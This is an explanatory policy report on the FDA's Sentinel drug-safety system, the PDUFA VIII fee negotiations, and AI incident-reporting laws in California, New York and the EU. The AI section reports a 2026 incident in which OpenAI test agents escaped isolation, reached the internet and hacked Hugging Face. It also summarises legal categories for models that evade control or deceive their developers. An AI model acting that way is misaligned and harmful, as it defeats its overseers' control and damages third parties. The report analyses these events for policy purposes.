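The most common problem was that ARIA could not identify the harm reliably. A validation study may not be enough, because about half of the concerns that lacked good or tested codes had another problem too. For cancers, the usual problem was too little follow-up time.

The FDA also has to judge how much error it can accept. Eight of the concerns involved progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers had tested a method of finding PML in claims, and charts confirmed 90% of the cases it identified. Bradley and colleagues used definitions with similar accuracy in the blood thinner study. But for PML, the FDA wanted either a chart review or a method developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, the group at issue.

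The reviewers had good reason to be stricter, because multiple sclerosis also damages the brain and can look like PML on a scan. Doctors may therefore enter the code for PML while they investigate a relapse. The 90% figure might not hold for these patients, and with so few true cases, a few false ones could change the result. Still, the decision shows that whether data are "sufficient" depends partly on the reviewers' standards.

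Confounding was the next most common obstacle. ARIA lacked the clinical data needed to adjust for it for 30 concerns, and lacked information from notes for 22. It was inadequate for nine concerns because patients might have been taking medicines bought without a prescription.

Sponsors usually leave pregnant women out of trials, so after approval the FDA often wants to know whether a drug harms the fetus in any way. ARIA, however, was built to test whether a drug causes a specific harm. Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA found ARIA insufficient 82 times at least partly because its programs could not do the required analysis, mainly because reviewers could not specify the harm in advance.

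FDA policy added to the number of pregnancy-related insufficiency findings. Sponsors often run pregnancy registries, which enroll women who take a drug and record how their babies fare, but many registries fail to recruit enough women. In 2019 the agency issued draft guidance proposing a second study based on existing health records. This led the FDA to issue two requirements for the same drug, one for a registry and one for a database study. The rise in findings may therefore partly reflect more demands on sponsors rather than a decline in ARIA.

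Sentinel has removed some of the obstacles. In 2018 it linked mothers' records to those of their babies, and it now has 11.8 million linked deliveries. The lack of this link had contributed to 24 insufficiency findings. In 2019 Sentinel adapted TreeScan to search for harms to the fetus without specifying them in advance. The FDA is testing how to combine registries with health records, and has promised that by September 30, 2027 it will have a standard process for choosing pregnancy studies.

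ARIA can check a warning from another source, as it did for modafinil and armodafinil, two drugs for excessive sleepiness. In 2019 an interim registry report suggested that babies exposed to these drugs during pregnancy had more heart defects than babies in the Atlanta area generally. The registry was small, and the mothers may have differed in other ways. Two ARIA analyses found no link with heart defects, and another in 2022 found none with other defects. The Operations Center's summary gives no confidence intervals, so it does not show how large a risk the analyses ruled out.

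Slow uptake is the hardest obstacle to remove because the FDA cannot increase the number of a drug's users in insurers' records. A shortage of patients contributed to 57 insufficiency findings between 2016 and 2021. The later figure of three is not comparable because it leaves out most pregnancy concerns, which involve only a small share of a drug's users. A sponsor can sometimes find more patients by recruiting at the specialist clinics that treat nearly everyone who takes a rarely used drug.

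### What the completed studies changed

Maro, Nguyen and colleagues also report that, by the end of 2021, the FDA had closed 54 of the 133 assessments it had begun in ARIA. Most often it decided to take no action. For 12 concerns, the results informed a label change. The FDA presented findings on 11 concerns to its advisers and issued public safety communications about five.

Some of these studies found or measured a real problem. One found more non-melanoma skin cancer with the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide than with another class of drugs, mainly in white patients who had taken large total doses. Another, which counts as three concerns, examined severe uterine bleeding in women taking any of three blood thinners and led to new wording on the labels of the whole class. A third, which included a review of patients' charts, found that 0.4% of people prescribed low-dose methotrexate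 had taken it at the wrong frequency, and the FDA revised the label to warn about this potentially fatal mistake.

From 2022 to 2024, Sentinel contributed to four label changes, one product withdrawal and five reviews of applications to sell a drug. After another 17 studies, the FDA decided no action was necessary.

One of the label changes began with a single published case of dangerously low blood sugar in an infant who had taken nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a growth of blood vessels. Doctors give beta-blockers to children for many unapproved purposes, and the FDA did not know how many children received them. Sentinel supplied figures on their use and on how often low blood sugar followed. Based on these figures, spontaneous reports, other published cases and data from poison centers, the agency added a warning to the labels of all beta-blockers.

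Sentinel has also helped the FDA remove restrictions. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that other drugs have not helped, can destroy white blood cells, so patients taking it used to need documented blood tests. Sentinel analyses showed how often this happened and how closely doctors and patients followed the testing rules. In November 2024, advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation requirement was unnecessary for safe use, and the safety program that imposed it ended in June 2025. The FDA used Sentinel similarly before ending a safety program for the bowel drug alosetron.

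Totals of these effects are difficult to compare. In user-fee talks with industry, the FDA credited Sentinel with contributing to 12 label changes, one withdrawal, the removal of two safety programs and 46 "post-market safety surveillance activities". The 12 cited earlier were safety concerns, several of which could share one label change, so the two figures cannot be added or subtracted. Counted by study, the public record through 2024 contains 119 drug studies, of which 87 were complete. Twenty-seven led to a decision that no further action was needed, ten informed a label change, and seven supported monitoring for new signals.

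"Contributed" is also a loose standard. The Sentinel Operations Center lists montelukast among its examples of studies that informed label changes and safety communications, although the FDA strengthened the drug's warning despite the Sentinel result.

### Useful reassurance and a thin record

A finding that requires no action can still be valuable. Without the ustekinumab study, doctors might have kept assuming that the drug was more dangerous than its alternatives, or the FDA might have strengthened a warning as a precaution. The result is also more credible than it would have been from Johnson & Johnson, which stood to gain from it. The FDA has some stake in the result too, since it approved the drug, but it chose a clear target in advance and had far more cases than it needed to reach it.

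The alternative was not necessarily faster, because a sponsor's study would also have had to wait for patients to start the drug.

A study that finds no safety problem is less reassuring if it was too small or measured the wrong thing, as the first dabigatran analysis and the montelukast study showed. A tally of "no action needed" doesn't separate such studies from stronger ones. In some cases, the FDA has started an analysis in ARIA and learned from it that the system could not answer the question. Years may then pass before anyone begins a more suitable study.

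Sentinel has also completed few studies for a system that holds the records of more than 100 million people. The program that replaces sponsors' studies finished assessments of four products in nine years, and only the one on ustekinumab led to a major adjusted comparison. The FDA's 322 actions on signals from spontaneous reports far outnumber Sentinel's 12 label changes, although some of those actions may have been precautionary and Sentinel takes on questions that are harder to settle.

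Adding linked health records to ARIA would probably increase the number the most, since missing clinical data is the most common reason for failure. It would also lead to more of the sufficiency findings that drug companies told the FDA they expect as Sentinel matures. But the linked records cover far fewer people than the claims, so they would help little with rare harms or new drugs that few people take.

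Outsiders cannot fully judge the record because the FDA has blacked out 31 of the 579 safety concerns. It has also blacked out 23 drug studies, in addition to the 119 it has disclosed. Secrecy can be justified early on, since announcing an unconfirmed suspicion might frighten patients into stopping a useful drug or prompt a wave of reports like the one about dabigatran, but that reason weakens once a study is finished.

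Much of the rest is hard to find. The FDA publishes its insufficiency memos and the results of ARIA analyses, but has no central, regularly updated database of all the concerns it has considered. The published entries are often incomplete, and different documents use different terms for the same thing. Drug companies have also asked the FDA to be more open about how it decides whether ARIA is sufficient, though they can at least learn the reasons when the agency orders them to do a study. A patient who wants to know whether anyone is still investigating a risk may have to search approval letters, memos and separate web pages, and the answer may be blacked out.

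## Who pays for Sentinel and who runs it: the negotiations of 2025–2026

Drug companies help pay for Sentinel through fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). They pay the FDA when they apply for a drug's approval and each year for approved products. Congress must pass a new law every five years for the FDA to keep collecting these fees. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a commitment letter, which lists what the agency promises to do in return. The current law, PDUFA VII, expires on September 30, 2027. The talks of 2025 and 2026 concerned PDUFA VIII, which would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) by BIO, a biotechnology trade group that took part in the talks.

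### How much of Sentinel the companies pay for

By law, the fees supplement the tax money that the FDA spends on reviewing drugs, as the FDA notes in its financial reports. Across the whole agency, however, fees supplied about nine-tenths or more of the increase in funding between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2026. The amount the FDA can spend in a year rose from $6.05 billion to $7.07 billion over that period, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*. Funding from taxes grew by about 2% and fee revenue by more than 30%.

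Sentinel uses both tax money and fees. A budget entry for Sentinel 3.0, the planned next version, lists tax funds alongside fees on prescription drugs, generics and biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs). The contract-tracking site Cleat reproduces the entry.

The contracts give a rough idea of the total cost. In 2019, according to Harvard Medical School, the FDA awarded the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute a contract worth up to $220 million over five years, or an average of up to $44 million a year. The FDA later raised that limit, both during the COVID-19 pandemic and for an extra year at the end. These figures don't show how much of the money came from drug companies.

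On December 10, 2025, the companies' negotiators asked the FDA for Sentinel's total spending in each year from 2018 to 2025, and how much of it came from taxes and how much from fees. The FDA answered that those were historical costs and that an upcoming request for bids would be a better guide to future ones. It also declined to give figures for individual projects, but it provided a breakdown of the staff by center and, a week later, by profession. The published minutes do not record that the companies ever received the spending figures.

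The industry had a fair reason to ask. It said it had supported Sentinel in the last two fee agreements, but that fees were supposed to add to tax money, not replace it. Without the figures, neither the companies nor the public can tell whether fees have replaced tax money. The answer also matters to patients, because a system that depends mostly on fees would be more exposed if the companies lost interest in it.

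### What the industry asked for

The FDA published minutes of its meetings with the industry under the title *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). The industry's negotiators on drug safety represented BIO and PhRMA, the trade group for large drug companies. One came from Amgen and another from Johnson & Johnson, the maker of Stelara, which Sentinel had recently studied. At the first meeting, on November 5, the FDA asked the companies to keep paying for Sentinel as it was and requested no money to expand it.

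On December 4 the FDA made its case for Sentinel, citing 784 analyses completed since 2016. It offered to give up two temporary items from PDUFA VII: $14 million for pregnancy projects and $2.25 million for research on negative controls, a way of detecting bias by testing outcomes that a drug cannot have caused. Both were due to end by September 2027.

The industry presented its counterproposal on December 10. The FDA recorded three main requests:

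- more openness about how the agency decides whether ARIA can answer a safety question
- wider access for sponsors to Sentinel's data and analyses
- a meeting every quarter at which the FDA would report on Sentinel

The request for openness is understandable, because a company close to approval wants to know whether it will have to run a study itself. The industry had also helped pay for Sentinel's development and expected the system to take over more of those studies.

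The minutes do not record why the industry wanted access to the data, but there are legitimate reasons to want it. A sponsor that sees only the summary results of an unfavorable study cannot test whether those results depend on a doubtful choice of method. A sponsor ordered to do its own study might also finish sooner with data that Sentinel has already cleaned and checked.

Companies already have some access. Each data partner decides who may use its records, and the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* points sponsors to IMEDS, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's program, which lets them use part of the network. The FDA published that update because PDUFA VII required it to, so access was on the agenda well before these talks.

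With wider access, a company could analyze the data in many ways and publish only the results that favored its drug, though it could not alter the FDA's own analysis. Selective publication would matter less if independent researchers had the same access and could publish the other results.

On December 17 the FDA replied that it would negotiate over parts of the counterproposal but that other parts were "not feasible". The FDA minutes do not list the parts it considered infeasible. Access to the data was probably one of them, because the agency told patient groups three weeks later that its agreements with data partners let only the FDA use the data.

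### The deal on concept briefs

In January the talks turned to a narrower complaint. When the FDA orders a study after approval, it may reject the sponsor's whole approach after the sponsor has written a detailed protocol. The FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products already reviewed short descriptions of planned safety studies, called concept briefs, before it approved a product. On January 7 the two sides discussed extending this practice to the drug center, according to the FDA minutes.

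By January 21, both sides saw value in voluntary briefs, which could improve the protocols and expose unacceptable proposals earlier (FDA). A week later, they agreed on the wording and, in principle, on the funding. The FDA recorded that the two sides needed no more meetings on drug safety. The industry also got regular meetings about Sentinel, but twice a year instead of every quarter.

These are modest concessions. Concept briefs may even increase the FDA's independence slightly, since the agency can object to a weak comparison group or an unsuitable data source before the company commits to it. The minutes record no request by the industry to choose which drugs Sentinel studies or to approve results before publication. The industry instead influenced what the FDA felt able to ask for. The agency entered the talks seeking only to maintain a system that, by its own analysis, often lacked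 the data to replace sponsors' studies.

### What patients, consumer groups and researchers asked for

Before the talks began, Public Citizen asked that consumer and patient representatives take part fully and equally (*Comments regarding the beginning of negotiations regarding PDUFA VIII*). The FDA consulted them in separate meetings instead.

At one of these, on January 9, 2026, participants said they were disappointed by how few of Sentinel's results had led to action, and questioned whether the system was good value compared with other ways of monitoring drugs. They also wanted public access to the data so that others could verify the FDA's findings. The FDA replied that much of the underlying Medicare and Medicaid data was available to researchers through a separate government-supported center. An independent team could use that data to repeat the Medicare study of dabigatran, for example,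 but not the comparison of rivaroxaban and apixaban in patients under 65, most of whom have private insurance.

The groups next discussed Sentinel with the FDA on April 20, almost three months after the agency and the industry had settled that part of the agreement. Several participants criticized the exclusion of independent researchers from the new twice-yearly meetings, arguing that access should not be limited for discussions of drugs already on the market. They also complained that Sentinel's existing public meetings left little room for substantive questions about psychiatric drugs, drugs in pregnancy and treatments for rare diseases. Others wanted the agreement to measure whether the fees were producing safer drugs, according to the FDA minutes.

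The objection to the meetings is strong. Companies will hear about Sentinel's plans and can comment on them directly, while researchers who might challenge a company's view will have to rely on public forums. Letting these researchers attend would not require the FDA to share any patient's records.

### The commitment letter of August 2026

The FDA released the proposed letter on August 13, 2026. Under it, the agency would support Sentinel 3.0 by continuing to invest in data infrastructure, processes, tools and training for reviewers, according to *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. For another part of drug safety, the letter sets a measurable target of responding within 90 days to 90% of companies' plans for assessing their special safety programs. As the firm summarizes it, the Sentinel commitment sets no target for how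 many safety questions will be answered or how quickly.

PhRMA and BIO supported the agreement. The FDA held a public meeting on September 16 and accepted written comments until October 16. The meeting's agenda, the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026), gave the FDA, BIO and PhRMA 15 minutes to present the drug safety section. Later, 22 outside speakers shared 75 minutes to comment on the whole agreement.

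The letter is still a proposal. The FDA has to consider the public comments, make any revisions and send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). If Congress does not pass a new law by the end of September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees. *PDUFA VIII* (2026), a commentary from the think tank American Action Forum, predicted that public comments were unlikely to reopen the negotiations but could influence the debate in Congress.

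### Sentinel 3.0

The FDA also plans to change who holds Sentinel's data and who analyzes it. Instead of sending programs to insurers, it would bring the records together on one platform, where its own staff could analyze them directly, the FDA told the industry in November 2025. In March 2026 it described three contracts that would make this possible:

| | Current system | Plan for Sentinel 3.0 |
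|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the data | Insurers and other partners take part through Harvard Pilgrim's network | One company, the data broker, licenses records from many suppliers |
| Storing the data | Each partner keeps its own records | A contractor operates a central platform that the government owns |
| Analyzing the data | Partners run programs that Harvard Pilgrim prepares for the FDA | FDA staff run analyses, and a third contractor offers complex studies as a service |

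The broker would remove patients' identities from the records and bear full legal responsibility for the data, according to the FDA's *Draft Request for Proposal_Sentinel 3.0_Tiers 1-6* (2026). This was a change from an earlier *Request for Information*, in which the FDA had considered separate groups of suppliers for insurance claims, linked health records, registries and other data, with several companies competing in each group.

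The March documents were market research, and the FDA stated that it would not award a contract based on them. On March 26, 2026, it gave Harvard Pilgrim a bridge contract, without competition, to keep the current system running. The FDA's *Contract for Sentinel System Bridge Contract of Services* puts the contract's value at $31,654,145. The contract covers ARIA, the linked health records and the management of the program, and its first period began on March 29. The FDA does not appear to have awarded a contract for Sentinel 3.0 since then.

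### More control, but one broker

On a central platform, FDA staff could look at the records behind an odd result themselves, which would remove a weakness of the current network. The agency would also depend less on Harvard Pilgrim.

But the FDA would depend on the broker. The current network can carry on if one insurer leaves, whereas the FDA could lose access to every source at once if a single broker went bankrupt, raised its price or quarreled with the agency. A company that can license health data on this scale probably also sells data to drug manufacturers, as several of Sentinel's present suppliers do. It would have little chance to bias a particular study, since it would not choose the question or run the analysis, but its commercial interests could still affect which records it offers, at what price and on what terms.

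The most important term may be the one that determines whether the FDA can keep the records it has already received when the contract ends. With those records, it can continue old studies while it looks for a new supplier. If it has to delete them, the government will own a platform without any data.

Access to patients' charts also matters, as the rotavirus study showed. In its earlier plan, the FDA asked suppliers of insurance claims for access to charts when necessary. A broker that removes patients' identities would have to keep a secure way to find the right hospital, or the FDA would lose one of its best checks on the data.

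The new contracts could help independent researchers. A central platform would remove the practical difficulty of running outsiders' analyses at many separate organizations. The legal restrictions would depend on the data agreements, and the FDA can now negotiate new ones. It could ask for a license that lets outside researchers check finished studies on the platform. That would probably cost more, because data companies make money by selling such access. In the published talks, the FDA did not promise such a license. It told the industry only that companies' access would depend on the agreements, much as it does now.

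### Ten new posts after the layoffs

According to FDA minutes, the agency proposed on December 4 to use part of Sentinel's fee money for ten full-time posts, replacing contractors' staff so that analyses could be run inside the FDA. Sentinel has completed 784 analyses since 2016, roughly 80 a year. Ten people is a small team for a system of this size, even though many of the analyses were simple counts, the ten would join colleagues already at the agency, and a contractor would remain available for complex studies. Losing two or three experienced analysts could delay much of the system's work.

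The risk is real, because the FDA had recently laid off staff. In the financial talks, the industry said it had not asked for the layoffs and objected to using fees for severance pay. The FDA maintained that the law allowed this use of the fees. The minutes of the drug safety talks do not show how many drug safety staff had left, so it is hard to judge how much expertise the agency lost. At the April meeting, patient and consumer groups doubted whether the FDA had enough staff to carry out the agreement.

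The proposed agreement would set aside money to restore staffing to its fiscal 2025 level, adjusted for terminated staff, and the FDA could spend it only on hiring and keeping people who work on drug review (Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*). The FDA named Sentinel as one of the priorities for new staff. But the agreement would also cut the PDUFA program's base revenue by about $48.3 million, mainly because the agency expects to save $56 million through administrative efficiencies.

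On staffing, the companies' interests largely match the public's. They want enough reviewers to decide on their applications promptly, and Gingery (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that they had proposed changing the fee formula to help the FDA add staff quickly. But new medicines bring them revenue and safety studies seldom do, so they have less reason to defend Sentinel's analysts than to defend the staff who review applications. The government, not the drug companies, made the layoffs. Moving the work from Harvard Pilgrim to the FDA would give the agency more control over its studies but leave them more exposed to the next round of government cuts.

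## AI incident reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

The new AI laws rely on reports of harm, as the FDA mostly did before 2007, and those reports come mainly from developers. None of the laws creates a system like Sentinel. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Each law sets its own threshold for which incidents developers must report, and the thresholds in California and New York are very high.

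### What applies in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If a developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it counts as large and has further duties.

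Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It copies California's main definitions but shortens the incident reporting deadline, one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, from 15 days to 72 hours (Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

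The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The duty applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). That is a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 of the Act sets no fixed deadline and requires only that developers report "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Most leading developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

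The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the rules take effect, the reporting duty applies to almost nothing.

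The delay postpones mandatory incident reports from banks, employers and other organizations that use high-risk systems. These organizations can observe harm independently of the system's provider, and Article 26 requires them to report serious incidents to both the provider and the national authority.

| | FDA's 15-day rule | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models |
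|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report? | Drug manufacturers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| What must they report? | Serious adverse events that the label does not list | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | Serious incidents involving health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
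| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report? | FDA | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, as in California | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
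| What is confidential? | Identities of patients and reporters | The whole report | The whole report | Trade secrets and other confidential information |
| What is published? | Individual reports, daily | An anonymized annual summary, from January 2027 | An anonymized annual summary, from January 2028 | No summary required |
| Maximum penalty | Court action or withdrawal of the drug's approval | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

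For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $1 million in California and $300 million in the EU. Both state laws limit these fines to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report its incidents, but the reporting provisions set no fine if it doesn't.

### An AI hack that the law did not cover

California and New York recognize four kinds of critical safety incident:

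- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.
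- The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Only the last kind can be reportable when nobody was harmed. The thresholds also produce odd results. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report the death if one person died, but if an unsupervised model stole $900 million, the theft alone would probably not be reportable.

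An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, and had switched off safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how they found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

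OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, but SB 53, the first state law on such risks, did not require OpenAI to tell the state. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this omission a mistake. The agents had clearly escaped OpenAI's control, but no death or injury followed, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category was the only plausible fit, and it would have required deception aimed at OpenAI itself.

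The EU's definition is broader. It includes serious harm to one person's health and serious harm to property, with no monetary minimum, and the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less certain whether the EU rules cover unreleased models. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the Act applies to systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions. But one of those exceptions is for research and testing before a product goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were being tested.

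### When the clock starts

California and the FDA both allow 15 days for reporting, but the deadlines work differently. A drug company's 15 days begin when it first receives the basic facts of a case, regardless of the suspected cause.

Under SB 53, the reporting deadline for a frontier developer starts to run only when it "discovers" a critical safety incident, so the developer must first decide whether an event qualifies. It may have to judge whether it lost control of the model, though the law does not define loss of control, or whether a deception showed "materially increased" risk. These judgments are difficult, and the developer has an interest in deciding that the event need not be reported.

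The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, narrows this loophole. Its 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first, so a company cannot delay its report by putting off that determination. The EU code's reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which also leaves the developer some room for judgment.

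### Reports from the public and from employees

Both state laws require a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident directly to the government. This resembles MedWatch, except that the state offices must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and anyone filing a report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A patient can tell the FDA about a stroke without explaining what caused it, but if an AI agent attacks someone's website, the owner may not know which company's model was responsible, let alone whether the model deceived its developer.

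SB 53 also protects employees, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling California's Attorney General or a federal authority that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower protections. Large developers must also let the covered employees raise such concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

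In the EU, anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority. These complaints are about violations rather than harm, so a person harmed by a model whose developer followed the rules has weaker grounds to complain. The AI Office has also had an anonymous channel for whistleblowers since November 2025.

No incident reports or official summaries under these laws appear to be public yet. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and California's first summary is not due before January 2027. After almost a year, outsiders cannot tell how many reports, if any, the Office of Emergency Services has received. The summaries may not reveal much either, because they must be anonymized and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Since there are only a few frontier developers, almost any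 useful detail could identify one of them.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit before the developer fixes it, and because a company may report more frankly if its competitors cannot read what it submits. These reasons are weaker once the developer has fixed the problem, but neither state law provides for releasing individual reports later.

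### The California Report's case for reporting

SB 53 grew out of a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, around the time he vetoed a stricter AI bill. The resulting report took its model partly from medicine, citing the FDA's databases of reports on drugs and vaccines. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that even perfectly designed safety rules cannot prevent every serious harm, so governments need to learn what happens after developers release their models. They expect four benefits:

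1. Regulators can learn of harms that nobody predicted. A definition based on outcomes, such as injury or financial loss, does not require officials to list every possible cause in advance.
2. Early reports can prompt companies to fix a problem before it causes a costly accident, and several reports together may reveal a weakness that many systems share.
3. Government and industry can respond faster if they record incidents in the same way and send the information to whoever can act on it.
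4. Reporting costs less than most other forms of regulation, since companies have to do something only when an incident occurs and agencies do not have to monitor them continuously.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a hybrid system that requires developers to report incidents and lets users report them voluntarily. They also want reports to reach agencies that already have authority over the kind of harm involved, so that a health regulator, for example, could act without waiting for a new AI law.

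The first argument is the strongest, and the history of drug safety supports it. But SB 53 only partly follows it, because the law defines a catastrophe by both its size and the ways a model could cause it.

The fourth argument has a drawback, as the FDA's experience shows. Reporting costs the government little because others do the observing, but for the same reason the FDA could not measure Vioxx's risk from reports alone. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that reporting is not a substitute for large studies.

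Such a study would include a count of how much people use each model, the denominator that incident reports lack. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the companies that host models could regularly publish numbers of downloads, users or queries. Developers have been especially secretive about usage. In a 2024 index of their openness, they scored an average of 15% on information about their models' effects after release, their lowest score in any area. SB 53 does not require any usage figures.

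The report suggests letting developers skip some mandatory reporting if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This is hard to defend, because good testing reduces the number of harms left to find but can still miss some. Even Merck's very large trial of RotaTeq could not have detected the vaccine's small risk.

### Four objections

Governor Hochul objected that the first version of New York's law imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York responded by adopting California's numerical thresholds. These make it clearer who must report, but they can miss capable models because, as Ansari explains, a model can make up for less training by doing more computation each time someone uses it. A capability that would normally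 take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24.

Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow, precise list of harms and revising it as reports come in. This makes sense only if someone can revise the list quickly. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office must recommend any changes it thinks the law needs, and it can consider additional reporting requirements on its own authority.

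**Over-reporting.** If the rules are too broad, companies may report everything to protect themselves, and officials may overlook the important cases. Bommasani and colleagues say this has happened in other fields. The FDA limits the problem by requiring urgent reports only for serious, unexpected events. AI laws are currently much more likely to produce too little information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, discusses how officials should sort incident information by urgency, but also says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

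A developer that reports an incident may be giving evidence to a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer. The California and New York laws both exempt reports from public records requests, but neither gives a company immunity for what it reports. New York's office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General, who can sue developers under the same law. Companies that fear liability might have lawyers strip useful detail from reports, or might investigate less so that they have less to disclose.

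One answer comes from aviation, where pilots and other staff can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Bommasani and colleagues note that safe harbors of this kind can encourage people to report. A safe harbor could protect a developer from a fine for an incident it reported promptly, without taking away a victim's right to sue. Drug companies have no safe harbor and face large lawsuits, yet they submit most of their urgent reports on time. FDA rules help by stating that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the AI laws could include the same kind of statement.

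Incident reports help little if an agency has too few staff to analyze them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be larger. New York's AI office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It has since opened registration for large developers, and the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit in November to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

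Few companies train models this large and the thresholds are high, so a small office should be able to handle the number of reports. Finding people with enough expertise is harder, because they have to understand a technical account of how a model escaped its controls well enough to notice what the developer left out. Companies and governments compete for such people. One person who helped write *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. States could pool their knowledge. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

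### Plans to widen the duty

The incidents of 2026 have shifted the debate toward broader reporting. In August, OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations that followed on November 18 include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still proposals, and the legal definition that did not cover the July hack remains in force.

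Congress has not passed a law that requires AI developers to report incidents. The three main bills on frontier AI would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so state reporting could continue. If the federal government adopts a reporting rule at least as strict as the state rules, California and New York can let developers follow it instead. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports, but SB 53 does not guarantee that California would. According to The Next Web, the six countries and ten companies that signed the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration, in November promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines.

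### A new source or a duty to disclose?

A regulator depends least on a company when people outside the company can observe the harm, report it, analyze it and keep the reporting channel running. Of these four, the AI laws do best at letting outsiders report harm.

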